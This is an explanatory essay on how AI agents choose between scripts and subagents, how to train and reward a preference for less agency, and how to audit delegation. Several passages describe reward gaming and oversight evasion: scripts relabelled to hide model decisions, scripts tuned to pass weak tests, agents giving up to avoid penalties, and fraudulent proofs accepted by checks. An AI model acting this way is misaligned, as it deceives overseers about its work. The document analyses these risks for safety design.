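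Larson doesn't report how often this happened, but even a low rate would matter. If the model wrongly marked an open change 1% of the time, about 10% of batches of ten open changes would contain at least one false mark. None of the steps needs judgement. A program can count the links in a message, look up the status of each change on the code-hosting service, and add the mark only if the status is "merged" or "closed".

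He therefore gave the harness a second way to run. By default, the harness loads a prompt and a set of approved tools when a trigger such as a new message arrives, and the model decides which tools to call until it has finished. If the developer writes `coordinator: script` in the settings, a Python program makes those decisions instead. The program has the same tools, files and trigger information as the model would. When a step needs judgement, the program can call a subagent for one specific decision and then take back control.

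The firm could run all three of its jobs this way, using a script to control the order of work and subagents only to compare conflicting pages. Larson allows such a subagent to have full access to tools, so the firm would have to restrict it to reading and searching.

Larson's engineers review the code for scripts before anyone uses it, because scripts have the same permissions as the model and any change to one can introduce new outside software. Writing the scripts takes little effort, since Claude Code can almost always turn the prompt into a working script on the first attempt.

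Larson added subagents to his system late. He often thought he needed them, but each time he found an alternative that felt more natural. The main agent could give a subagent a prompt and selected files, which kept long documents out of its own context window. He didn't find this particularly important for the company's work. Subagents became very useful only once scripts could call them.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

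The strongest example in favour of large-scale delegation is the work on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer can check from beginning to end, which took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had produced another in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The second team used about a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long.

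No fixed program could have written the proof, and a single agent would have taken far too long. A thousand agents worked for 28.7 hours, a total of 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one agent more than three years at the same rate. Even if half of that time went to waiting or duplicated work, using only one agent would have been severe under-delegation.

The two teams also coordinated differently. In the September project, agents at first lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating well. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed for this kind of mathematics, solved the problem. Prove2Me records how each statement depends on smaller ones and can list the unproved pieces that are ready for work. Instead of such a platform, the November team had one lead agent, 999 helpers and a shared Postgres database.

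The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A database can group changes into a transaction and apply either all of them or none, so many agents can write to it at once without corrupting each other's entries. Apart from the roles of lead and helper, nobody told the agents how to organise themselves. This supports the view that better models need less hand-built structure.

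Several controls limited what the team could do. Each agent worked on its own small virtual machine without internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed along its calls to the model and its requests to the database and the shared code. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents also had separate machines because, when about 100 of them shared one, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart.

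Automatic checking was the main thing that let the agents work at this scale. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, and a grader checked what they submitted to the shared version. An agent could therefore build on another agent's result without rereading its proof or trusting its report. A failed proof wasted time but didn't mislead other agents, so errors didn't accumulate across handoffs as they do when agents pass on summaries.

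Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement means what people intended. Martin and colleagues supplied the 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and the definitions those statements used. This left the agents less room to prove an easier statement under the same name. Checks can still fail. In the DeepMind incident described earlier, agents found fraudulent proofs in a library of accepted work.

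The nine-fold gain in speed doesn't measure the benefit of a larger team, because the November agents also ran on a newer model and had more to start from. They began with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in the main proof) already proved in the September project, a list of 59 intermediate milestones, and a one-sentence sketch of the proof route. Martin and colleagues call it a toy experiment.

The firm has nothing like Lean to check a search for contradictions. The project is a better guide for work such as converting a large program to another programming language, if thorough tests already exist. Its division of labour also fits the least-agency rule fairly well, because models searched for the proofs while ordinary software kept the records and checked whether each proof was valid.

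### Agreement, disagreement and measurement

Guide writers mostly agree that a separate job title isn't enough reason to create a subagent. Willison warns against splitting work among dozens of specialists and thinks subagents are mainly useful for saving space in the main agent's context window. In Anthropic's example, a developer building a new feature also needs to know how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can trace that through the code and return only the answer. Larson also considers context and parallel work the best reasons to delegate.

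Their advice rests on very different amounts of published measurement.

| Advice | Who gives it | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Use code for steps that need no judgement | Soldani, Larson | None; Larson describes one failed workflow without counting its errors |
| Fold subagents into one agent with skills | Anthropic | One unnamed customer's running time, roughly halved |
| Give one agent a few general tools | Neubig | Similar success with a bare harness on 100 short tasks, at lower cost |
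| Keep separate parts of a job in separate contexts | Willison, Larson | Estimated savings of 2% to 30%, calculated from finished runs |
| Use a large team for long work that divides into parts | Martin and colleagues | 28.7 hours against 11 days, with a newer model and a head start |

The advice to prefer a script has been tested the least, although it may also need the least testing, since a program can obviously read the word "merged" reliably. The advice is more doubtful for jobs like (b), where code alone does worse and the question is how much model judgement to add. None of these measurements compares a script or workflow with a subagent on such a job.

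The guides disagree about review and security. Willison thinks a main agent can review its own work perfectly well if it has tokens to spare, while Soldani wants a fresh subagent that hasn't seen the reasoning behind the work. The finding that models more readily accept their own wrong answers supports Soldani's view. On security, Anthropic lists separate permissions as a strength of subagents, but Larson doubts that giving subagents less access makes a system meaningfully safer and grants only that it adds friction. How much friction it adds depends on whether the harness enforces the limits, since a subagent can inherit looser permissions from the main agent.

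They also disagree about where to begin. Anthropic's 2024 advice was to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it improves results. Larson starts every workflow with a model in charge and rewrites it as a script if it proves too slow or unreliable. His order makes sense when a workflow runs every day and early mistakes do little harm, because the model's runs show which steps need judgement. It makes much less sense for a single pass over 800 live pages, because the firm would discover the model's mistakes only after they were on the live pages.

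## Training an agent to choose the simpler means

In addition to using guides and product defaults, a developer could train the model itself to tend to choose the simpler means, even when no instruction mentions the subject. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this directly, by letting an agent choose between a script and a subagent and rewarding it for leaving less to a model's judgement.

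In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found none that gave an agent credit for deciding not to start a subagent. Such credit is hard to work out because, when an agent delegates and succeeds, the record of the run doesn't show whether it would have succeeded alone.

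Models already have strong habits about how often they delegate. On its accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about one in eight, according to *APEX-Accounting* (2026). The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, because it wasn't associated with better scores. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where the prompts neither required nor forbade subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none.

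Two experiments come close to training an agent to choose between writing a script and delegating. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a main agent by returning to the same point in a run, trying several plans from there and giving a higher reward to the cheaper ones. An ordinary record of a run doesn't include this comparison between plans. The trained agent beat the strongest earlier systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points across two sets of subagents. However, every option in its plans was another agent, so it could never choose a script.

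In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put tools and subagents in one list, with a cost for each, and trained a model called ParaManager to choose among them. But the reward includes up to one point for working in parallel and using varied tools, as much as for a correct answer. If ParaManager solves a problem with one piece of code, it earns three points, one each for correctness, format and economy. It earns nothing for parallel work or variety, provided that the thresholds for those are above one call and one tool. A wrong answer reached through several tools in parallel, within budget, also earns three points.

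### Principles, examples and comparisons

Developers can train an agent to prefer simpler means by writing that preference down as a principle. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude uses it to write practice conversations with suitable replies and to rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later models on the results.

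To teach the least-agency rule, a developer could start with a principle such as "Prefer a script when you can write down the steps beforehand, because people can read a script before it runs." A model would then invent jobs the principle applies to, draft a plan for each, and use the principle to criticise and rewrite the plan. The developer would train the model on the rewritten plans. Including the reason should help in cases the developer didn't foresee. For example, a nightly script with no end date has little agency, but a model that has learned why scripts are preferable may recognise that people will have trouble stopping this one.

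The weakness of this method is that nobody has to carry out the plans, so a model may give a high rank to a plan for a script that would fail. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) found that models often misjudge whether they need a tool. Small estimators that read the models' internal states improved these decisions for most of the open-source models in the study.

A developer can instead train the model to imitate finished work. The developer has an agent do each job by several means, checks the results, and keeps the least agentic run that succeeded. The model then learns to reproduce the agent's part of that run. Tool outputs stay in the record as context, but the model doesn't learn to predict them.

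Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, used imitation to teach a model the opposite habit, delegating to other agents. They wrote a harness whose instructions encourage a main agent to hand searches to subagents, ran it on hard research questions, and kept the main agent's records from runs that ended in a correct answer. They then trained a fairly small model on these records. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 43.4 to 68.1.

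Before training, the model never started a subagent, even in the same harness. Afterwards, subagent calls made up more than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp. Imitation can evidently give a model the habit of delegating, and it could probably do the same for writing scripts.

Delegation may account for only part of the gain. When Lan and colleagues removed the subagent tool, the trained model scored 52.0 on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5 for the untrained model. Their training data included no runs without the subagent tool. A correct answer shows that delegation worked in that run, but the task may not have needed it.

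A developer can also train the agent on comparisons between two runs of the same job, one using a script and the other a subagent. A judge picks the better run. A natural instruction to the judge is to prefer a successful run to a failed one and, if both succeed, the run with less agency.

This instruction favours scripts more than it seems to. Suppose a subagent succeeds 90% of the time and a script 85%, independently of each other. In 1,000 pairs, both succeed in 765, only the script succeeds in 85, only the subagent succeeds in 135, and both fail in 15. If the judge skips the pairs in which both fail, it prefers the script in all 850 pairs where the script succeeds, and the subagent in the other 135. Even if the script succeeded only 48% of the time, the judge would prefer it more often than the subagent, by 480 pairs to 468.

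The instruction breaks ties between single runs, whereas the tie-breaker form of the rule, which it resembles, breaks ties between success rates. Keeping the least agentic successful run for the agent to imitate does the same. To avoid this, the developer can run each means many times on each kind of job, compare the success rates, and only then decide which runs to prefer.

### A price on agency

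Reinforcement learning can include the trade-off in the reward itself:

R = S − λC − μA

S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost, and A is the degree of agency. This is the penalty form of the rule with cost as a separate term, so λ now weights cost and μ weights agency.

Suppose the subagent succeeds 90% of the time, the script succeeds 85% of the time, and they cost the same. If agency is 1 for the subagent and 0 for the script, the subagent earns 0.90 − μ on average and the script earns 0.85, so the script earns more once μ exceeds 0.05. If the subagent also costs four cents more and λ is 0.5 per dollar, the subagent earns 0.02 less, and the threshold for μ drops to 0.03.

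In a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times and becomes more likely to repeat the choices from runs that scored above the group's average. If it starts a subagent in every attempt, the penalty μ lowers each score and the average by the same amount, so it has no effect. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes a related problem, in which an efficiency reward gives every run in a group the same score and the agent learns nothing. The developer therefore has to make sure that each group includes some runs that delegate and some that build a tool, perhaps by making subagents unavailable in half the attempts.

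Training also needs many runs when the two means are nearly equal, though a wrong choice then does little harm. With μ at 0.06, the script's average reward is only 0.01 higher, and it would take about 8,700 runs of each to detect that difference at two standard errors. With μ at 0.20, the difference is 0.15, and about 39 runs of each are enough.

The alternative to penalizing delegation is to set a hard limit on it. *Mosaic* (2026) describes such a limit in reinforcement learning for research agents, where the main agent can start only a set number of subagents in each run. If it requests more, the harness rejects the request with a message to continue with its own search tools or give an answer. The subagents can't start subagents of their own.

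A limit on subagents is the same for every job. If the limit is zero, the agent must use the script even on a job where the script succeeds 20% of the time and a subagent 80%. With a penalty of 0.10 per subagent instead, the agent would delegate that job but still use the script where a subagent's success rate is only five percentage points higher. A limit of four subagents allows delegation on the hard job, but it gives the agent no reason to use fewer than four on the date conversion.

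A limit is better than a penalty when the harm from too much agency rises sharply past some point, for example when a person can supervise only a few agents at once. A limit also holds no matter how much the agent expects to gain by breaking it. A developer can use both by penalizing each subagent and limiting the total.

There is no established way to set μ. Zhang found that researchers chose the weights by hand in every combined reward in the collection. A single value also can't suit both an internal index and pages that customers read. Some models already let users choose the level of reasoning effort. A developer could similarly train on runs with different values of μ, stating the value in each prompt, so that the firm could set μ for each job.

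### Ways to game the price

An agent in training learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. If A depends on the name of the means, the agent can write a "script" that sends every page to a model and edits the page according to the reply. A is then 0 because the means is called a script, even though a model makes the decisions on all 800 pages.

If A counts only subagents, the agent can go through all 800 pages itself and make as many decisions as the subagents would have. Penalties can also favour delegation by accident. *History Matters* (2026) penalises each agent less for passing on a task than for doing it, which gives agents at the top a reason to delegate simple tasks.

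A hastily written script that passes weak tests is harder to catch. Suppose a date script is right 85% of the time but passes 95% of the developer's tests because the tests include no links or ambiguous dates. The script then scores above the 90% subagent even if μ is zero, and any penalty on agency widens the gap. The developer should therefore measure S with checks that the agent can't see, such as a comparison with the dates in the firm's publishing software.

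The formula can also favor giving up over delegating. Suppose a subagent succeeds at a hard job 30% of the time and no simpler means works. With μ at 0.40, delegating earns −0.10 on average and giving up at once earns zero, so the agent learns to give up. In *OTC*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem when they added a bonus for using few tools. Their model earned more reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

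They solved this by multiplying the two parts, which here would give R = S × (1 − μA) before costs. A failed run earns nothing, whichever means it used, and delegating the hard job earns 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, which is better than giving up. In the original example, the script now scores higher once μ exceeds 0.056 instead of 0.05. The change matters more when success is rare. If a subagent succeeds 10% of the time and a script 5%, the script scores higher when μ is above 0.05 under subtraction, but only when it is above 0.50 under multiplication. Multiplying therefore penalizes delegation less on hard jobs.

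To deal with misleading labels, which multiplying doesn't fix, the harness can count the actions that models choose during the run, whether the model runs the main agent, runs a subagent or is called by a script. The count starts when the main agent starts carrying out its chosen means. Decisions made while writing a script count as cost instead, because people can read the script before it changes a page.

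Suppose a subagent takes three actions on each page, or 2,400 on the whole website. If the developer divides every count by 2,400, the means score as follows.

| Means for the date conversion | Actions chosen by a model | A |
|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | 0 | 0 |
| "Script" that lets a model choose one edit per page | 800 | 0.33 |
| Main agent working page by page | 2,400 | 1 |
| Subagents working page by page | 2,400 | 1 |

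The workflow for the one-sentence summaries would also score 0 by this count, because its model calls don't choose actions. The developer could give such calls a small weight, so that a workflow scores above a script and well below a subagent.

The count is reliable only if the harness records every call to a model. The harness can send these calls through a single gateway, as Anthropic did for its team of 1,000 agents, and block scripts from reaching any other AI service. It should count actions rather than replies, because a model can request many actions in one reply.

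An agent could still read all 800 pages while building its script and store an answer for each one in the code. The run would then show no decisions. This is less worrying than hidden model calls, because the reading counts toward C and a person can check the stored answers before the script applies them.

### Penalties for needless tool calls

OTC is the best-known experiment with a penalty on an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues assumed that a given model needs some minimum number of tool calls to answer each question. They estimated this minimum, n, as the fewest calls in any of the model's correct attempts so far. In their main variant, the reward for a correct answer with m calls is sin(πm/(m + n)) when n is above zero. If n is 1, the reward is 1 for one call, 0.87 for two and 0.59 for four. A wrong answer gets no reward. When the model can answer without tools, a similar formula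 lowers the reward with each call.

They trained small Qwen models and compared them with models whose reward depended only on correct answers.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy and calls per question, usual reward | Accuracy and calls per question, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 44.9%, 3.3 calls | 44.4%, 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 38.0%, 3.7 calls | 36.6%, 1.0 |
| Bamboogle | Search | 37.5%, 3.6 calls | 25.0%, 0.8 |
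| AIME 2024 | Code | 26.7%, 2.0 calls | 20.0%, 0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 23.3%, 2.3 calls | 17.5%, 1.3 |

On the first two tests, the model lost little accuracy and used about 70% fewer searches. On Bamboogle, which wasn't part of the training and has questions that require several facts, the model often stopped searching too soon. A second variant of OTC made 1.8 calls on the same test and scored 39.1%. Wang and colleagues call the results for code preliminary. The loss on AIME 2024 was two of its 30 competition problems.

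The later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, reports a maximum reduction in calls of 68.3%, down from 73.1% in the earlier version.

These results show that a penalty can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but the least-agency rule needs a different penalty. OTC penalizes every tool call equally, whether it is a search, a calculation in code or anything else, so it moves work from tools into the model's own reasoning. For the website, the agent would use fewer scripts and the model would make more of the decisions. A reward for the least-agency rule would penalize the model's decisions, and would penalize scripts only for their cost.

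Later work tried to reduce tool calls without losing accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty. It cut tool calls by 44.4% on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy by 6.6 points over its baseline. It allowed one call per problem where OTC allowed three, so its results aren't directly comparable with OTC's. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against evidence such as charts, added OTC's efficiency term to its reward. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by four to five points on two tests.

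*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may stop a model from trying tools, so it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. An agent penalized heavily for using subagents from the start could learn to avoid them in the same way. To prevent this, the developer could keep μ near zero until the agent can write working scripts and delegate well, and then raise it.

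*CARE-PO* criticises OTC for using the fewest calls in the model's own correct attempts as its reference point, because that number shifts as the model changes. If an agent has only ever solved a job with subagents, even its correct run with the fewest calls will include one, and a reward built this way would treat that run as the ideal. Runs without the subagent tool would help here as well.

### Rewards for parallel work

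Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to start subagents by reinforcement learning. Its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives this reward:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards starting subagents, because the model otherwise tended to settle into doing everything alone, which the report calls serial collapse. The second rewards subagents that finish their work, because the model could otherwise earn the first reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The last rewards success at the task. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only success counted at the end. It trained only the main agent and left the subagents' model unchanged.

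It also limited each run's critical steps, a measure of elapsed time that adds up the main agent's steps and those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 steps. If the main agent spends one step starting ten subagents that take ten steps each, the run has 11 critical steps and 101 steps in total. If the subagents repeat each other's work and take 20 steps each, the run has 21 critical steps and 201 in total. By this measure, it is still nearly five times as fast as the single agent, although it takes about twice as many steps in total.

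On broad web searches, the swarm raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Kimi reports on its website that running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

This design does not penalize scripts themselves. A script that finished a job in two steps would score very well on critical steps, and by the end of training subagents earn no bonus. The push toward subagents comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Moonshot wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step budget, so that splitting the work was naturally the better strategy. One example is downloading files on a large scale, which a short script could do with a loop. If the agent never meets tasks on which a script beats a swarm, it has no reason to learn when to write a script instead.

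SearchSwarm has the same limitation, since its harness encouraged delegation and its questions needed long searches. Its main agent did do some work itself. On two tests that involve calculation, it ran Python code in 12% to 15% of its tool calls, more often than its subagents did. Even so, an agent with either kind of training might well start subagents for the date conversion out of habit.

Developers have good reasons to train agents for parallel work. In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that working in parallel makes agents more accurate, saves time and uses memory more efficiently. They cite Anthropic's research product, in which a team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Faster runs also let developers test their own improvements sooner. Ho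 and Denain expect price-sensitive customers to resist the extra cost, but think that much work, especially coding, is valuable enough to justify it.

They also expect training to reduce waste, including the "tendency to spin up 50 agents on simple tasks". That would reduce over-delegation only where it wastes money or time. Training would still favor a subagent that is cheap, fast and slightly better than a script, even if the firm would prefer work it can read and stop. Benchmarks seldom measure whether a firm can read and stop the work, so a developer probably has little reason to add μ to the reward unless customers ask for it.

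### Tasks that teach when to delegate

An agent that never delegates can look well trained if its training tasks seldom call for delegation. A better set would consist of matched tasks, as similar as possible except for one feature that changes the right choice.

| Less agency is right | More agency is right | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Convert dates in four regular formats: script | Convert dates such as "the week after the spring sale": one model call per page | Whether anyone can write the rules beforehand |
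| Summarise each page from its own text: workflow | Summarise each page together with any pages it depends on: subagents | Whether the number of steps is known |
| Compare promises on 10 pages: main agent alone | Compare promises on 800 pages: main agent with read-only subagents | Whether the text fits in one context window |
| Change a phone number on 800 pages: script | Change a phone number on one page: main agent by hand | Whether a script would repay the work of writing it |

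The last row stops the agent from learning that a large job always calls for subagents. The wording should also vary within each column. If every delegation task contained the word "research", the agent could learn to delegate whenever it sees that word, rather than when the task gives it a reason to.

The developer should determine the right answers by testing rather than intuition. It can run every means at least 40 times on each task and keep only the pairs for which the results clearly support different choices. *Partial Routing* (2026) offers a starting point that takes less work. It sorts the steps in records of an agent working alone into recurring kinds of subtask, and labels each kind as delegate, keep or decide case by case. The developer would need to add a label for scripts. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, has a usable rule in one of its setups, where the main agent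 is told to delegate only if the subtask takes more than one step and produces something that can be verified independently. That agent can't choose a script, because it has no shell and can't write files.

The mix of training tasks and the penalty on agency have to be chosen together. Suppose a script and a subagent both succeed 95% of the time on half the tasks. On the other half, the script succeeds 20% of the time and the subagent 80%. The two cost the same to run, and the subagent's agency is 1.

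| Average reward | Always uses a script | Always delegates | Chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks need a subagent, μ = 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Half the tasks need a subagent, μ = 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| One task in ten needs a subagent, μ = 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.835 | 0.925 |

With μ at 0.1 and half the tasks needing a subagent, an agent that always delegates loses only 0.05 in reward compared with one that chooses correctly, so it has little incentive to improve. If only one task in ten needs a subagent, an agent that never delegates also loses only 0.05. With μ at 0.3 and an even split of tasks, always delegating and never delegating lose the same amount. Above 0.6, never delegating gets the highest reward on every task, so the agent can't learn from the training set when to delegate.

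There is some evidence that models can learn when to use one agent instead of several. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that designs a team for each problem, and the model assigned more of the easier problems to a single agent. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), a classifier sent 282 medical cases to one agent and 840 to a team, based on features such as how many specialties a case involved. Sorting the cases this way gave results that were on average 10 percentage points better than the single agent's and 5.5 points better than the team's. The single agent solved about 300 cases that the team did not, which suggests that the team's discussion sometimes spoiled a correct answer. Both experiments concern the choice between one agent and several, so it remains untested whether the same training would teach an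 agent when to write a script.

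## Auditing whether an agent chooses the simpler means

A developer who has trained an agent to prefer simpler means still has to check how it behaves on real jobs, and so does a firm that relies on a product's defaults. An audit can estimate how often the agent uses a subagent needlessly, how often it avoids one it should have used, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Rates and counts

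The over-delegation rate is the share of jobs needing no subagent on which the agent starts one. The under-delegation rate is the share of jobs needing a subagent on which it starts none. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 jobs need a subagent. One agent delegates exactly those 30, and another delegates 30 of the other 70. A count of subagents would be the same for both, but the first agent has made no mistakes, while the second has an over-delegation rate of 43% (30/70) and an under-delegation rate of 100%.

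Delegation counts are also a poor measure of quality. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 started 4.9 subagents per task in one harness, yet scored 0.8 points lower there than in another. Grok 4.5 delegated less often and was the only model whose score clearly rose.

Delegation counts can also reflect the harness more than the model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the six models that most often delegated without being told to all ran in Claude Code. They were Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 (74 of 100 runs), GLM-5.3 Flash (74), Qwen3.8 27B (53), DeepSeek V4 Flash (45) and Claude Fable 5 (44). Grok 4.6, the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ran in their own maker's harness. Grok 4.6 delegated in 5 runs, and the others never did.

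Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code and never delegated. According to a bug report the paper cites, this version of Claude Code instructed Opus 5, but no other model, not to start subagents unless the user asked. GPT-5.6 Sol started no subagents in Codex but used them on 154 of 166 tasks in *MS-Eval*, where the instructions explain when to delegate and give examples. The tasks also differed, so the instructions may not account for the whole change, but neither figure can be taken as Sol's fixed habit.

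Before counting mistakes, the auditor has to decide whether the least-agency rule is a tie-breaker or a penalty. In the invented test of one-sentence summaries, for example, using subagents was correct under the tie-breaker but would count as over-delegation under the penalty. An audit should therefore report the difference in quality and cost alongside the mistake rates, so that readers who weigh agency differently can draw their own conclusions.

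### Test tasks with a known answer

The most controlled method is to give the agent jobs whose simplest adequate means the auditor already knows. The auditor can build these jobs the same way as the matched training tasks, but the agent must not have trained on them. The agent gets each job in its normal harness, with every means available and no hint about which to use. The auditor records which means the agent tries first, what it switches to after a failure, and whether it finishes the job.

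*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for tools with different permissions. Each of the 544 scenarios in its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The researchers had two models judge every tool separately and kept only the tools that both considered sufficient. Human experts then removed scenarios in which a standard tool fell short or the difference in power was unclear.

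The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 used one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. A test of delegation should include similar failures. For example, the date script could time out on its first run, and the test could record whether the agent runs it again or starts subagents.

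*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios and separated early use of a powerful tool from use after every standard tool had failed once. The original measure counted only early use, but late use was also unnecessary because the standard tools would have worked on a second call. Labelling each tool with its privilege level mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. In the best case, labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of jobs completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

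The study measured completion because an agent that gives up also makes fewer powerful calls. An audit of delegation needs to measure completion too, since an agent that never delegates and never finishes would have an over-delegation rate of zero.

### The scores in MS-Eval

*MS-Eval* applies this method to subagents. Its 166 office tasks cover areas such as course management, company data and academic research. Annotators judged that 89 tasks needed subagents and 77 did not. For each of the 89, they wrote a plan of which subagents to start and when. The researchers then compared four set-ups with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

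| Set-up | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subagents for planning, exploring and editing | 52.8% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Specialised subagents, such as a financial analyst | 16.8% | 57.1% | 20.8% |
| General subagents, with a compulsory planning step | 15.7% | 61.0% | 17.6% |
| General subagents, with the annotators' plan supplied | 2.2% | 1.3% | 39.1% |

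The quality index is the product of two numbers. One is an F1 score for how well the agent's subagents match the annotators' plan. The other is the average of three comparisons with a single agent, on success, speed and cost, where 50% means the two did equally well.

With the annotators' plan, the agent delegated nearly perfectly but succeeded only about as often as a single agent. It needed 13% fewer critical steps (the measure of elapsed time used to train Kimi K2.5) but cost about 3.2 times as much. The annotators had aimed to maximise parallel work and keep exploration out of the main agent's context window. They didn't label tasks by whether a script would be enough, although the main agent could run Python code. Some of the 89 tasks might therefore not need a subagent under the least-agency rule.

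The researchers then tested eight models with the specialised subagents. The table shows the share of needless delegations, calculated from the published rates, and the change in success relative to the same model working alone.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Needless share of delegated tasks | Change in success, points | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 38% | +4.2 | 24.6% |
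| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 38% | +10.2 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 37% | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 23% | +10.2 | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 38% | +1.2 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 47% | −21.7 | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 30% | −4.2 | 13.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 28% | +3.6 | 6.3% |

If an agent delegated every task, 46% of its delegations (77/166) would be needless, so GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were no better than delegating everything. Its low under-delegation rate therefore doesn't show good judgement. Kimi K3 was the only model that beat its single-agent runs on success, speed and cost, but it came fourth because it often ignored the annotators' plan. Kimi K3 arguably behaved best for someone who wants less agency.

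An agent can also start a needless subagent as part of an otherwise sensible delegation. In one literature review, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly used five subagents to search for papers in parallel, then started a sixth to write the document. The sixth took 70 steps, while a single agent had finished the whole job in 51. An auditor should therefore judge each subagent separately instead of judging the job as a whole.

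The comparison with single agents does not isolate the effect of delegation, which is a problem for any audit of this kind. Across the eight models, the set-up with subagents did better in 625 cases and worse in 703. In 305 of the 625 better cases, the main agent never started a subagent, so the improvement must have come from the different instructions or from chance. An audit needs repeated runs from the same starting point to separate the effect of delegation from chance.

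### Replaying a delegation

A replay can test whether a cheaper action would have worked as well, which a successful run alone can't show, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) points out:

1. The auditor saves the state of the job just before the agent delegates, including the files, the conversation and any running programs.
2. The auditor restores that state several times and lets the agent delegate as it originally did.
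3. The auditor restores it several more times and has the main agent write a script, or do the step itself.
4. The same hidden checks score every result, and the auditor compares success, cost and the number of actions a model chose.

The second step matters because a rerun can turn out differently by chance. Canale and Soulis (*ReplayRCA*, 2026) used this kind of control to test whether models could repair failed runs in a simulated online shop. They let the original agent continue five times with one action replaced and five times with that action unchanged, then subtracted the second success rate from the first. Before each change, they checked that the replay had reproduced everything the agent originally saw.

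Five runs are too few to judge one delegation, but the firm can pool runs across many delegations. Suppose it replays 60 delegations, each five times with a subagent and five times with a script. The subagents succeed in 270 of 300 runs (90%) and the scripts in 264 (88%). If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is from about seven points worse for scripts to three points better. A firm willing to accept a success rate ten points lower could conclude that the subagents were unnecessary on average, but one willing to accept only five points lower would need more replays. Runs from the same starting point tend to have similar results, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

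Restoring the saved state can fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored identical copies of 24 saved states in which tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

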